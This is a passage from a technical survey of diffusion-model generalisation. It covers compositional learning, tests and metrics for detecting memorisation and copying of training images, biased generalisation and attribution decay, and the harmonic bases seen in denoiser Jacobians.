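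Results on photographs partly support the claim that models preserve marginals. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compares how often attributes occur in training and generated images for a face dataset and a clothing dataset. The shifts in frequency were mostly small, but they were larger for a GAN and small diffusion models than for large diffusion models.

It seems less certain that models treat features independently. Liang and Fiete (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, trained diffusion models to place a blurred spot at given horizontal and vertical coordinates. The models learned the two coordinates together instead of separately, even when one was much better represented in the data. This finding and that of Zhao and colleagues can both be true, because Liang and Fiete studied how models learn, while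 Zhao and colleagues measured only the final output.

### Combining features on request

Most later studies of combinations use conditional models, which take a description of the desired image as input. These studies therefore test whether a model can generate an unseen combination on request, whereas the 2018 models generated new combinations unprompted.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used three features with two values each: circle or triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training set contained large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one feature. The diffusion model learned these four combinations first. At around the 20th pass through the data, it learned the combinations one change away from a training combination. It suddenly learned the small blue triangle, which is two changes away, at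 around the 40th pass.

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by multiplication. An image is correct only if all its features are. Suppose that each of n abilities has a probability p of being learned at every step, independently of the others. The probability of having all of them after t steps is

(1 - (1 - p)^t)^n.

If a model has a 50% chance of having each of three abilities, it has only a 12.5% chance of having all three, but at 90% each, the chance is 73%. The combined ability thus appears suddenly partly because of how it is measured, and an average over the three features rises more smoothly. In the experiment, colour also delayed the other two features because the model learned it last.

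Which combinations are missing from the training set can matter more than how many are missing. When one feature value appeared only on triangles in training, the model generated triangles even when the description specified a circle with that value. Fine-tuning on a missing combination did not fix this. On photographs of faces, the order in which the model learned combinations only partly matched the theory, because it learned one unseen combination before some of those in the training set.

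In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of model can matter, although Zhao and colleagues had found that it hardly did. Diffusion models succeeded at unseen combinations, while MaskGIT, which assembles an image from a fixed vocabulary of discrete codes, did badly. When Farid and colleagues changed one design choice at a time between these models, the largest improvement came from predicting continuous values instead of codes, even without diffusion. The GANs and VAEs in the 2018 study also produced continuous pixel values, so the older result may hold only among such models. Farid and colleagues also found that the model failed on several unseen combinations when they randomly removed a tenth of the feature labels during training.

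The dependence on the number of training combinations has held up best. Jeong and colleagues built sets with 100 possible pairs, such as ten sphere colours with ten cube colours, and withheld up to 80 of them while keeping the number of images about the same. Accuracy on the withheld pairs fell as their number grew. More images helped but did not remove the decline. With half the pairs withheld, wrong colours were usually similar to the right ones and wrong counts were usually off by one, while errors in the angle between two objects had no clear pattern. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, report that the variety of combinations also matters more than the amount of data for networks that recognise images. It remains unclear whether accuracy depends on the number of combinations or on their share of all possible ones, because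 the two change together in Jeong and colleagues' design.

Models can also fail to extend a feature beyond its training range. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes models trained on CLEVR scenes with a few objects at specified positions. When given more positions than in training, some models placed an object at each, while others did not.

### Why combinations become interchangeable

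Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for recombination in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*. Their data are strings generated by an artificial grammar. A symbol at the top expands into s symbols according to one of m equally likely rules. Each of those symbols expands in the same way, producing a string of length d = s^L after L levels. The m expansions of a symbol are synonyms, since exchanging one for another leaves the string grammatical.

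A model can discover synonyms because they occur in the same contexts. Once it treats them alike, it can do the same with groups of synonyms one level up. Correlations become weaker at each level, and detecting them requires more data. With v symbols per level, Favero and colleagues estimate that learning the rules up to level ℓ takes on the order of

v m^(ℓ+1)

training strings. For s = 2, m = 4, v = 8 and L = 4, this gives about 8,000 strings for the whole grammar, which can produce 8.6 billion. The requirement grows as a power of d instead of exponentially, so data with this structure escape the curse of dimensionality.

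In experiments, the amount of data a U-Net needed increased with m as predicted, and a simple algorithm that groups symbols by their correlations needed a similar amount. Models trained on too little data generated strings that were correct locally but not as a whole. Coherence also spread from short to longer distances during training on real text and photographs. A language diffusion model first produced plausible groups of words and only later connected sentences, and an image model learned textures before whole objects.

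This would also explain the threshold in the pie experiment. With 10 combinations, each of the nine horizontal positions occurs about once, so nothing in the data suggests that positions are interchangeable. With 100, each occurs about 11 times, alongside various sizes and colours. But Favero and colleagues did not test such images, and their grammar has a strict hierarchy that pies lack. They also ended training once the error on held-out data stopped falling, because their networks were large enough to memorise the training set. Their theory therefore describes what a network learns before it begins to copy training examples, but not how long that period lasts.

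## How generalisation is detected and where the usual measures fail

Researchers need measures of novelty and fidelity to tell when a network starts copying its training examples and how close it came to the true distribution before that. A model that generates noise or copies can score well on the usual measures.

### Likelihood and sample quality

A model whose density is close to p gives held-out images a high average log-likelihood. One would expect good samples from a model with a high value, but Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed that the two are largely independent in high dimensions. Let r(x) be the density of an excellent model and u(x) the density of pure noise. Now build a third model that outputs noise 99% of the time and a sample from the excellent model otherwise. Its log-density at any image x satisfies

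log(0.01 r(x) + 0.99 u(x)) ≥ log r(x) - log 100.

Mixing in the noise therefore lowers the log-likelihood by at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats per image (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). On CIFAR-10, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. Spread over the 3,072 values of an image, 4.6 nats is 0.0015 nats per value, which disappears when results are rounded to two decimal places. This limit does not depend on the number of pixels, while log-likelihoods grow in proportion to it.

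Conversely, a lookup table of training images, with imperceptible noise added to each, generates perfect-looking samples but gives held-out images almost no density. If this table replaces the noise in the mixture above, the model copies its training set 99% of the time but loses at most 4.6 nats of held-out log-likelihood, so held-out likelihood cannot rule out copying either. It is still informative for some uses, such as filling in missing pixels, because there the good component of the mixture outweighs the bad one. A separate problem is that some models give unfamiliar kinds of image a higher density than their own test data.

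For models without a computable likelihood, researchers used to fit a kernel density estimate to generated samples and measure the likelihood of held-out images under that estimate. Theis and colleagues found this substitute even less reliable. On handwritten digits, a simple clustering model scored 313 nats, while samples from the true distribution scored only 243.

### Searching for copies

A more direct test of novelty finds the training image nearest to each generated image and checks whether it is suspiciously close. A fixed distance does not work as the threshold. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the example of a generated picture that is very close to a training image in pixel distance, but equally close to many others, because they all contain a blue sky. One common remedy is to count a sample as a copy only if

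d₁/d₂ < 1/3,

where d₁ and d₂ are its distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses this rule for models trained on 4,096 grey face images.

The ratio test misses a copied image if the training set contains that image twice, because the copy is equally close to both and the ratio is near one. Pixel distance also reacts strongly to changes that people hardly notice. In an example from Theis and colleagues, shifting a CIFAR-10 image by two pixels made a different training image its nearest neighbour. A model that stored slightly shifted training images would therefore pass the test. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the ratio did not distinguish between different models on CIFAR-10.

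Many studies therefore compare images through SSCD, a network trained to recognise edited copies of a picture. It turns each image into a list of features, and the studies count a pair as a copy if the cosine similarity of their features exceeds about 0.5 or 0.6. With such features, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) showed that diffusion models trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces copy them. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) applied SSCD to images generated from real users' prompts, and about 1.2% scored above 0.5. Some of these were false alarms caused by simple textures, but the search covered only part of the training data, so it could not find every match.

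None of these thresholds comes with an error rate. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) supply one with a permutation test. They take a model's samples, a set of training images and an equally large set of held-out images from the same source, and compute how much more the samples resemble the training images than the held-out ones. They then shuffle the "training" and "held-out" labels many times, repeating the calculation each time. If the model does not depend on which images it was trained on, the true labelling is equivalent to a random one, so a result more extreme than 95% of the shuffled ones has at most a 5% chance of occurring.

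In one experiment, small U-Nets were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, and 500 samples were drawn from each network. A sample counted as a copy if its distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Different training images copied |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 |
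| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

Copying almost stopped at 1,000 training images here, whereas the face models still copied at 3,000. The training-set size at which copying stops depends on the network, the data, the criterion and the length of training. When Majhi and Bagchi trained a network on 1,000 images for three times as long, it produced 24 copies instead of two.

The choice of statistic determines what the permutation test detects. Majhi and Bagchi applied the test to 24 diffusion models, VAEs and GANs that copied nothing or almost nothing. When the statistic was the share of samples whose nearest real image was a training image, the test was positive for seven of the models. When the statistic counted only near-duplicates, it was positive for none. The seven positive results are correct, and they show that an overfitted model's samples can depend on its training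 images without copying them.

An older test for copying checks whether generated images lie closer to the training set than held-out images do. At its usual threshold, it flagged 10 of the 24. The test can give a false positive even for a model that has never seen the training set. In one example, the data come from a ten-dimensional Gaussian and the model samples from a narrower Gaussian with the same centre. Its samples lie near the centre, close to every real point, so the test score indicates strong evidence of copying.

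Large text-to-image models can reproduce the layout of a training image without copying its pixels. Majhi and Bagchi generated 1,826 images with Stable Diffusion from prompts known to trigger memorisation. Only 2.1% were pixel-level copies, but most of the others reproduced the layout of a training image, so a pixel-based test would miss nearly all of the memorisation. Majhi and Bagchi instead used SSCD features and a comparison group of prompts for images that the model had not memorised, and identified 36 of 61 source images as memorised at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

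### Distances between distributions

Fidelity is usually measured by a distance between generated and real images. Marion and Wu found that comparing the distances to the training and test sets does not reveal overfitting, even though a gap between training and test performance does so in supervised learning. They trained U-Nets on the first 2,048 to 16,384 images of CIFAR-10 and kept 5,120 test images for comparison. They used small training sets because copying does not appear on large datasets within a feasible amount of training. Their main run used 2,048 images, a network with 92 million parameters, batches of 16 images and a learning rate of 10^-4. Other runs varied these settings, which affect when copying starts.

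Throughout training, Marion and Wu recorded the denoising loss, the share of samples with an SSCD similarity above 0.6, the FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another, averaged over many one-dimensional projections of the data, where it is easy to compute. They calculated it on the same image features that FID uses.

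The FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance came out nearly the same against training and test images, even while the model went from new images to copies. The triangle inequality explains why. For any distance W,

|W(q, training set) - W(q, test set)| ≤ W(training set, test set).

The right-hand side does not depend on the model, and it is small because both sets are samples from p. A model that reproduces every training image equally often has a distance of zero from the training set. Its distance from the test set is the expected distance between two fresh samples from p, so it scores about as well as a perfect model that generated the same number of images.

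The test loss did reveal overfitting, since it began to diverge from the training loss around when copying started. But it is a poor guide to visual quality. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt or class label during generation, makes images look better while lowering their likelihood. Marion and Wu conclude that no standard metric they tracked separates novelty from fidelity, and they list finding such a metric as an open problem.

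Marion and Wu had also expected the two distances to fall until copying began and then rise. Instead, the distances fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. In supervised learning, the term describes test error as models fit their training data more closely, but here even the distance to the training images followed this pattern. For a while, the network had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the data. Marion and Wu suspected that it learned to remove strong noise before weak noise, but they found no meaningful pattern when they separated the loss by noise level, and the effect remains unexplained. They point out that it is also visible in the face experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, who do not comment on it, but they did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a simpler curve for 16,384 CIFAR-10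 images, with FID falling steadily until copying began and then slowly rising. Double descent therefore does not occur in all diffusion models, or even in all those trained on CIFAR-10.

Copying can raise or lower FID, depending on how the copies are distributed. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026), a study of medical scans, FID improved as the proportion of duplicated training images rose. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a model that copies and one that generalises have almost the same Fréchet distance to the training data. FID does worsen when a model copies a few images over and over, but only because the samples become less varied. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model trained on a set in which some images were repeated hundreds of times. About a third of the 50,000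 samples it generated were copies, and the FID of the full set was 26.46. With the copies removed, it was 4.70, close to the 3.90 of a model trained without repetitions.

### Two models with no training image in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues introduced a test that needs neither a similarity threshold nor a reference distribution. They removed duplicates from a set of celebrity faces, drew two non-overlapping subsets, and trained the same U-Net architecture on each. Both networks then generated an image from the same initial noise. If the learned distribution depends on the particular training images, the two images should differ.

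With 1 to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own subset. With 1,000, the samples resembled a training image but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the closest images in either subset. The denoising error showed the same transition. A network trained on one image denoised it almost perfectly but failed on others, while with 100,000 images the errors on training and test images matched at every noise level. Agreement between two networks is stronger evidence of generalisation than these matching errors, because two different functions can have the same average error. The results were similar on pictures of bedrooms and with a different convolutional network, so the finding is probably not specific to faces or to the U-Net.

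The test works because the distribution a diffusion model represents uniquely determines its score. Two models with the same score and the same starting noise follow the same path to the same image. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) point out in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that GANs and VAEs lack this property. Rotating a GAN's noise space changes which image each noise vector produces but leaves the distribution of images unchanged. Two GANs could therefore represent the same distribution and still turn the same noise into unrelated images.

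Near-identical outputs show that model variance is low, but both networks could share the same error, just as two Gaussians fitted to large sets of photographs would. Wang and colleagues tested how much of the agreement such a simple model accounts for. They restricted the denoiser to a linear function of the noisy image y, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian to the training images. The best such denoiser is

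D(y) = m + C(C + σ²I)^(-1)(y - m),

where m is the mean of the training images, C is their covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. It shrinks y towards the mean, most strongly in directions in which the data vary little.

Wang and colleagues compared this model with U-Nets and transformers trained on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. The linear model was even more consistent across the two sets than the networks, and its blurry faces resembled theirs. Samples closer to the linear prediction also agreed better across the sets, though the correlation was only 0.24. Splitting the faces into sets with different means or variances made the networks agree much less. Much of the agreement therefore comes from simple statistics that any two large random samples share. The networks' sharp details must come from something else, and the networks disagree more in those details than the linear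 theory predicts.

The same experiments also show that a network can stop copying before it learns the distribution accurately. Networks trained on up to 1,000 faces mostly copied them. At 3,000, their samples were no closer to their own training images than to those of the other set, but they looked too much like the average face, with smooth skin and backgrounds. The samples varied too little in the directions that carry medium and fine detail, and this error disappeared only at about 30,000 images. Between those sizes, the networks would pass a test for copying although their distribution was still visibly wrong.

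Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured model bias on artificial images for which the best denoiser is known. The models' errors were small where the best denoiser works in a basis that follows the contours of the image, and larger where it does not.

### Bias towards the training data before overfitting

Many practitioners stop training when the test loss is lowest, assuming that the network has not yet begun to memorise. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*. They trained 15 U-Nets on disjoint sets of 1,024 grey face images each, 32 by 32 pixels, and compared the images that pairs of networks generated from the same noise. The outputs became more alike early in training and then less alike, well before the test loss reached its minimum. By that minimum, two networks could generate clearly different faces, each with features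 of its nearest training image. No face was an exact copy, and the average share of samples with a nearest-neighbour ratio below 1/3 never reached 0.1%.

They call this phase biased generalisation, because the network still improves on new data while its samples move closer to the training set than fresh samples from p would be. They checked this on a known distribution, using strings of 16 symbols from a four-level grammar similar to that of Favero and colleagues, whose exact denoiser can be computed. With 12,000 training strings, networks trained on separate sets began to diverge from each other while still approaching the exact denoiser. With 5,000 strings the biased phase was longer, and with 70,000 the bias was negligible.

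In another experiment, the network had to remove noise added to strings. It recovered training strings more often than unseen ones when its test loss was lowest, but equally often earlier in training, when its samples were least biased.

A decomposition of the loss shows why the test loss does not register this bias. For each symbol, let x be a vector with a one for the correct symbol and zeros elsewhere, let e be the exact probabilities given the noisy string, and let m be the network's probabilities. The loss is then

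-x·log m = -e·log m - (x - e)·log m.

The first term measures how closely the network matches the exact denoiser. The second averages to zero on new data, because e is by definition the average of x given the noisy string. It does not average to zero on the training set, so the network can lower its training loss by shifting its outputs towards the training strings. On average, only the first of these terms contributes to the test loss, which keeps falling as long as the network gets closer to the exact denoiser overall.

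Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the bias to the order in which networks learn. A training set of a given size is large enough for networks to learn the lower levels of the grammar reliably, and two networks agree while they learn those levels. The data are too few to determine the next level, so each network learns an approximation that depends on its own training strings. The test loss still falls, because the approximation is better than ignoring that level.

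However, this can happen without a network or an optimiser. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also built a model by spreading probability around the training strings, giving weight 1 to the training symbol at each position and weight e^(-ε) to every other symbol. Large values of ε give the empirical score, and ε = 0 gives random strings. At the ε with the lowest test loss, the samples were already too close to the training set. This is the same bias-variance trade-off that sets the best width for Rosenblatt's window. The variance has already begun to rise by the point of lowest total error.

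The finding is compatible with that of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, whose networks agreed when trained on 100,000 faces, about a hundred times as many. But it means early stopping is not enough when privacy matters and data are limited. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not test large models or high-resolution images.

### Structural memorisation

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found a difference between seen and unseen images in much larger models. They use the term structural memorisation for any systematic difference in how a model treats training and unseen data, whether or not its samples are copies. Their first measure is the relative gap in denoising error at noise level σ,

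G(σ) = (L_val(σ) - L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ),

where L_train and L_val are the mean squared errors on training images and on unseen validation images. They calculated it for EDM and EDM2, two widely used families of diffusion models, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gap grew with longer training and larger networks and was larger for smaller datasets. Eventually the error on unseen images began to rise while the error on training images continued to fall.

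The gap was concentrated at intermediate noise levels. At very high noise, the best guess is close to the average of all images, so it makes no difference whether the network was trained on the image underneath. At very low noise, the noisy image already shows almost everything, and the network can return it nearly unchanged. Memorising a particular training image helps only between these extremes. Kaiser and Kollmann reproduced this pattern using points on a circle and a denoiser with a controlled amount of added error. A larger error smoothed the pull towards individual training points and reduced the gap.

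A gap on noisy training images does not prove that generated images are affected, because generation starts from pure noise and its intermediate images can differ from noisy training images. Kaiser and Kollmann therefore stopped generation partway, let the network predict the final image, and used DINOv2, a pretrained image-recognition network, to compare this prediction with its 20 nearest neighbours in the training set and in the validation set. The predictions were closer to the training images, and increasingly so with longer training and larger networks. Their similarity to the validation images never fell, so the samples improved while moving closer to the training set.

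Kadkhodaie and colleagues, by contrast, saw no gap in denoising error at 100,000 faces. Network size and training time may explain the discrepancy, since the gap grows with both. The gap also grew when Kaiser and Kollmann divided CIFAR-10 into more classes and conditioned the network on the class, which leaves fewer training images for each condition. Text prompts are an extreme form of such conditioning. Researchers do not yet know how any of these differences relate to copying in finished images or to the leakage of private data.

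### Attribution decay

The studies above compare a model's output with its training data as a whole. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) test whether an output depends on any single training image. They generate the same image again without each training image in turn, keeping the initial noise and everything else the same. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that results. If it is small, no single training image was necessary for the output.

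Training a new model for each removed image would take far too much compute, so Dai and Gifford averaged the predictions of several networks, each trained on a different part of the data. They assigned each image to a different combination of networks, with all combinations the same size. To remove an image, they drop the networks that saw it. Because the combinations are distinct and equal in size, at least one of the remaining networks has seen each of the other images. Few networks are needed, since 20 networks have 184,756 combinations of ten.

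They built 24 such ensembles from seven datasets, with 256 to 162,770 training images. The average radius fell as a power of the number of training images, which they call attribution decay. The fit was good for pixel distance (R² = 0.85) and weaker for a distance based on image content (R² = 0.59). The radius also fell when they removed all images of one person or all works by one artist.

Averaging over networks could itself weaken each image's influence, so Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits. For training sets of 256 and 1,024 images, they trained one model on the full set and one with each image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. It also fell when they always removed the same fraction of the data, so the fact that one image makes up a smaller share of a larger set does not fully explain the drop.

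A nearest-neighbour search can wrongly attribute a generated image to a training image. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a landscape whose closest training image was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. With all of Jones's works removed, the ensemble generated almost the same landscape. Such false attributions became more common as the training sets grew. Resemblance to a training image is therefore weak evidence that the output depended on it, unless the resemblance is close enough to count as a copy.

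Removing one image is a milder test than replacing the whole training set. A model may hardly change when one of its 1,000 training images is removed, yet still differ greatly from a model trained on 1,000 others. Attribution decay is also compatible with biased generalisation, because samples can be biased towards the training set as a whole without depending on any one image.

If the training set contains an image twice, removing one copy leaves the other, so a model could reproduce the image exactly and still have a small counterfactual radius. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because large datasets contain the same features many times, and they expect that removing duplicates might make outputs easier to attribute. Their averages also give little information about rare events. Dai and Gifford note that commercial models trained on about a billion images still produce near-copies,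 at a rate of around one in a million.

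## Denoising in bases that follow the contours of an image

Two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces learn nearly the same denoiser. To find out what kind of function they learn, and why the learning algorithm arrives at it from so few images, Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured how a trained network's output responds to small changes in its input.

### The Jacobian of a denoiser

The Jacobian of a denoiser D at a noisy image y is the matrix J(y) whose entry in row i and column j is the change in output pixel i per unit change in input pixel j. For a greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels, the size in most of these experiments, the matrix has 6,400 rows and 6,400 columns.

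The networks contain convolutions, normalisation layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed every additive constant from them. For a given y, each ReLU then multiplies its input by either one or zero, so the whole network acts as a product of matrices. That product is the Jacobian, and therefore

D(y) = J(y) y.

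If J(y) is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors e_k of unit length, with real eigenvalues λ_k. Each eigenvector is itself an image, and the formula becomes

D(y) = Σ_k λ_k ⟨y, e_k⟩ e_k,

where the coefficient ⟨y, e_k⟩ measures how much of the pattern e_k the noisy image contains. The network in effect splits y into patterns, multiplies each coefficient by a shrinkage factor λ_k, and adds up the results. A factor near one keeps a pattern, and a factor near zero removes it together with its noise. Older denoisers do the same with fixed patterns such as sine waves, whereas here both the patterns and the factors change with y.

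The best possible denoiser has a symmetric Jacobian without negative eigenvalues, because the Jacobian equals the covariance of the clean image given y, divided by σ². For trained networks this is only approximately true, as Graikos, Jojic and Samaras note in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026). The equation D(y) = J(y) y comes from removing the network's additive constants, and the best denoiser need not satisfy it. For the two training points at -1 and +1, the best denoiser returns 0.96 at y = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, but its derivative times y is only 0.14. In a network with additive constants, the eigenvalues still show which changes in the input affect the output, but the shrunken patterns no longer add up to the output.

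### Why sparse coefficients mean low error

A formula known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the expected squared error of a denoiser as the average over noisy images of

2σ² Σ_k λ_k + ‖y - D(y)‖² - σ²d.

The first term grows with the number of patterns that the denoiser keeps, and the second grows with how much it removes. For the best denoiser, the error equals σ² times the average sum of the eigenvalues. If this denoiser fully keeps 64 patterns out of 6,400 and removes the rest, 1% of the noise energy remains.

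How few patterns are enough depends on how well they fit the image. Consider a fixed basis in which the clean image has coefficients c_k. The noise adds an error of variance σ² to each of them, and multiplying the noisy coefficient by λ gives an expected squared error of

(1 - λ)² c_k² + λ² σ².

The error is smallest at λ = c_k²/(c_k² + σ²), where it is between half of min(c_k², σ²) and min(c_k², σ²). A coefficient well above the noise level therefore contributes about σ², and one well below it contributes about its own square. The total error is small if the image is sparse in this basis, meaning that a few coefficients are large and the rest are tiny.

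Suppose the squared coefficients, sorted by size, fall like k^(-(α+1)). The number M of coefficients above the noise then satisfies M^(-(α+1)) = σ², so M = σ^(-2/(α+1)). Together they contribute Mσ² = σ^(2α/(α+1)). The squares of the remaining coefficients sum to about M^(-α)/α, which is of the same order. The total error is therefore proportional to

(σ²)^(α/(α+1)).

On logarithmic axes, the plot of error against noise variance is a straight line with slope α/(α+1). For α = 4 the slope is 0.8, and reducing the noise variance tenfold reduces the error by a factor of 6.3. For α = 1 the slope is 0.5 and the factor is 3.2. A steeper slope does not necessarily mean a better denoiser, since returning the noisy image unchanged gives a slope of one.

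This calculation chooses λ from the clean coefficients, which a real denoiser does not have. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proved in the 1990s that comparing the noisy coefficients with a threshold gives the same error up to a logarithmic factor.

A basis chosen for the particular image makes the coefficients sparser. In the extreme case, the first basis vector is the clean image itself and all other coefficients are zero. Nobody can find that basis from the noisy image, so the choice has to be restricted to a dictionary of possible patterns. If the number of patterns grows only as a power of d, the basis that best fits the noisy image achieves the same slope as one chosen with knowledge of the clean image. This restriction is a form of inductive bias, which keeps the estimate stable if the dictionary is small and accurate if its patterns suit the image.

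### Oscillations along contours

Kadkhodaie and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for a U-Net trained on 100,000 faces, at a test face with noise of σ = 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The eigenvectors are patterns that oscillate along the contours of the face and within its smooth regions, and their frequency rises as the eigenvalue falls. The coefficients of the clean face decrease quickly in this basis. The researchers call it a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis because the patterns follow the shapes in the image and resemble the overtones of a vibrating string.

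Earlier work on denoising explains why such patterns would be useful. *Beyond sparse denoising in frames* (Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat, 2025) compares several families of hand-designed patterns. Wavelets are small and square, so covering an edge takes many of them, and each retains some noise. The error with wavelets falls only in proportion to σ, a slope of 0.5, however smooth the edge is. Curvelets are elongated, with a length proportional to the square root of their width, and achieve the best slope for contours with α = 2 and no corners. Bandlets adjust their length and direction to the contour and achieve the best slope for every α, but their dictionary grows quickly with the variety of shapes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the learned bases as similar to bandlets but more flexible.

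The eigenvectors for faces do not by themselves demonstrate an inductive bias. The Jacobian of the best denoiser depends only on the data and the noise, so if harmonic patterns suit faces, an accurate denoiser should have them whatever its architecture. Oscillation is weak evidence, because sine waves are the eigenvectors of any covariance that stays the same when the image shifts. To distinguish a bias from a good fit, Kadkhodaie and colleagues created images for which theory gives the best basis.

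### Images with a known best basis

In one set of images, a contour separates two smoothly varying regions, and α controls how smooth the contour and the regions are. The best possible slope is α/(α+1), and bandlets achieve it. U-Nets trained on 100,000 such images came close to this slope for several values of α. The U-Nets' eigenvectors oscillated within the two regions and along the boundary, and were more localised along rougher contours. A network of 21 convolutional layers without downsampling gave similar results. Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat later found that a U-Net achieved the optimal slope on larger images with corners, for four values of α between 1 and 2.

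These results show that the networks can learn harmonic bases where such bases are the right choice, but not that the networks prefer them. From a good slope, we also cannot infer the constant factor in the error or the mechanism behind the denoising. U-Nets have small square filters, typically 3 by 3 pixels, without the elongated patterns of curvelets or bandlets. Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat built a much simpler denoiser by applying one set of square wavelets to the image and a second set to the absolute values of the result. In simulations, it reached the same slopes as the U-Net but had higher errors, and its optimality is still a conjecture.

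The images of disks are a better test for a bias. The disks vary in horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness, so the images lie on a curved five-dimensional surface in the space of all images. At low noise, a small piece of this surface is almost flat. The best denoiser keeps the five patterns that correspond to small changes in these properties and removes everything else. Its error is 5σ², compared with 6,400σ² in the noisy image.

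After the U-Net was trained on 100,000 disks, its first five eigenvectors closely matched these five patterns. But the next eigenvectors, which oscillated along the edge of the disk and in the background, also had eigenvalues clearly above zero, so the network kept patterns that nothing in the data justifies keeping. As the noise decreased, the curvature of the surface should have mattered less, yet the network kept more of these extra patterns, and the slope of its error stayed below the optimal value of one.

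Kadkhodaie and colleagues found the same kind of excess with even simpler data. They trained the 21-layer network on a single face multiplied by different positive numbers, so the best denoiser keeps only the face. The first eigenvector was nearly identical to the face, but the next ones were two-dimensional waves with non-zero eigenvalues. The error had the right slope over most of the noise range but was too high throughout. On sine waves that varied only in phase and strength, the network again kept more wave patterns than it needed.

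These extra patterns are the most direct evidence of a bias towards harmonic bases. But they are a property of the whole learning algorithm, and could come from the architecture, the optimiser, or stopping training before the unwanted eigenvalues reached zero.

In the last test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces with the same random permutation. In principle this makes denoising no harder, since one could restore the original order, denoise the face and shuffle it again. But the U-Net had a much higher error and a lower slope than on ordinary faces, and its eigenvalues decayed more slowly. This shows that the network depends on neighbouring pixels being related.

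When Kadkhodaie and colleagues put the shuffled pixels of the eigenvectors back in order, they still saw oscillations that followed the face, though these were noisier and less well aligned with its features. The filters had only covered pixels from scattered parts of the face, so the oscillations must come at least partly from the statistics of faces, not from the convolutions alone.

### The missing definition

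Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of these bases. They suggest that the harmonic structure comes from the convolutions, whose eigenvectors are sine waves, and that the adaptation to contours must come from the interaction between convolutions and ReLUs. Neither suggestion has been proved. Without a definition, researchers have to recognise the bases by eye, and they cannot calculate how large the dictionary is or how many training images a network needs to learn to use it. The slopes cannot be used to work out the number of images, because they describe how the error falls with the noise, not with the size of the training set.

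The networks were also small, with 7.6 million parameters in the U-Net and 700,000 in the 21-layer network. Exact theory covers only much simpler models. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, 2025) derives the distribution generated by a two-layer network and calls the general effect of architecture "still largely open".

Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, propose a definition that does not depend on training. They treat the output F of an untrained network as a column of numbers and compute the matrix

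G = average of F Fᵀ

over a million random initialisations. They conjecture that an architecture learns data best along the eigenvectors of G with the smallest eigenvalues. To test this, they trained small U-Nets and transformers on images of 16 by 16 pixels that varied along only one eigenvector at a time, and the results followed the predicted trend. When they used noisy versions of one image as input, the eigenvectors for the untrained U-Net already oscillated and followed the shapes in that image. This supports the idea that the architecture contributes to the patterns.

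However, G does not define the same bases. The U-Net learned data worst along the eigenvectors of G with large eigenvalues, which have low frequencies, whereas a trained denoiser, judging by its Jacobian, keeps low-frequency patterns most fully. Floros and colleagues also transformed handwritten digits, faces and CIFAR-10 images so that their directions of greatest variation aligned with the eigenvectors of G with the smallest eigenvalues. This brought the generated distributions closer to the data in sliced Wasserstein distance, so the U-Net's bias is not ideally matched to ordinary images, at least by that measure. The experiments were small, and Floros and colleagues do not expect this distance to track visual quality.

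### A mechanism in a simpler network

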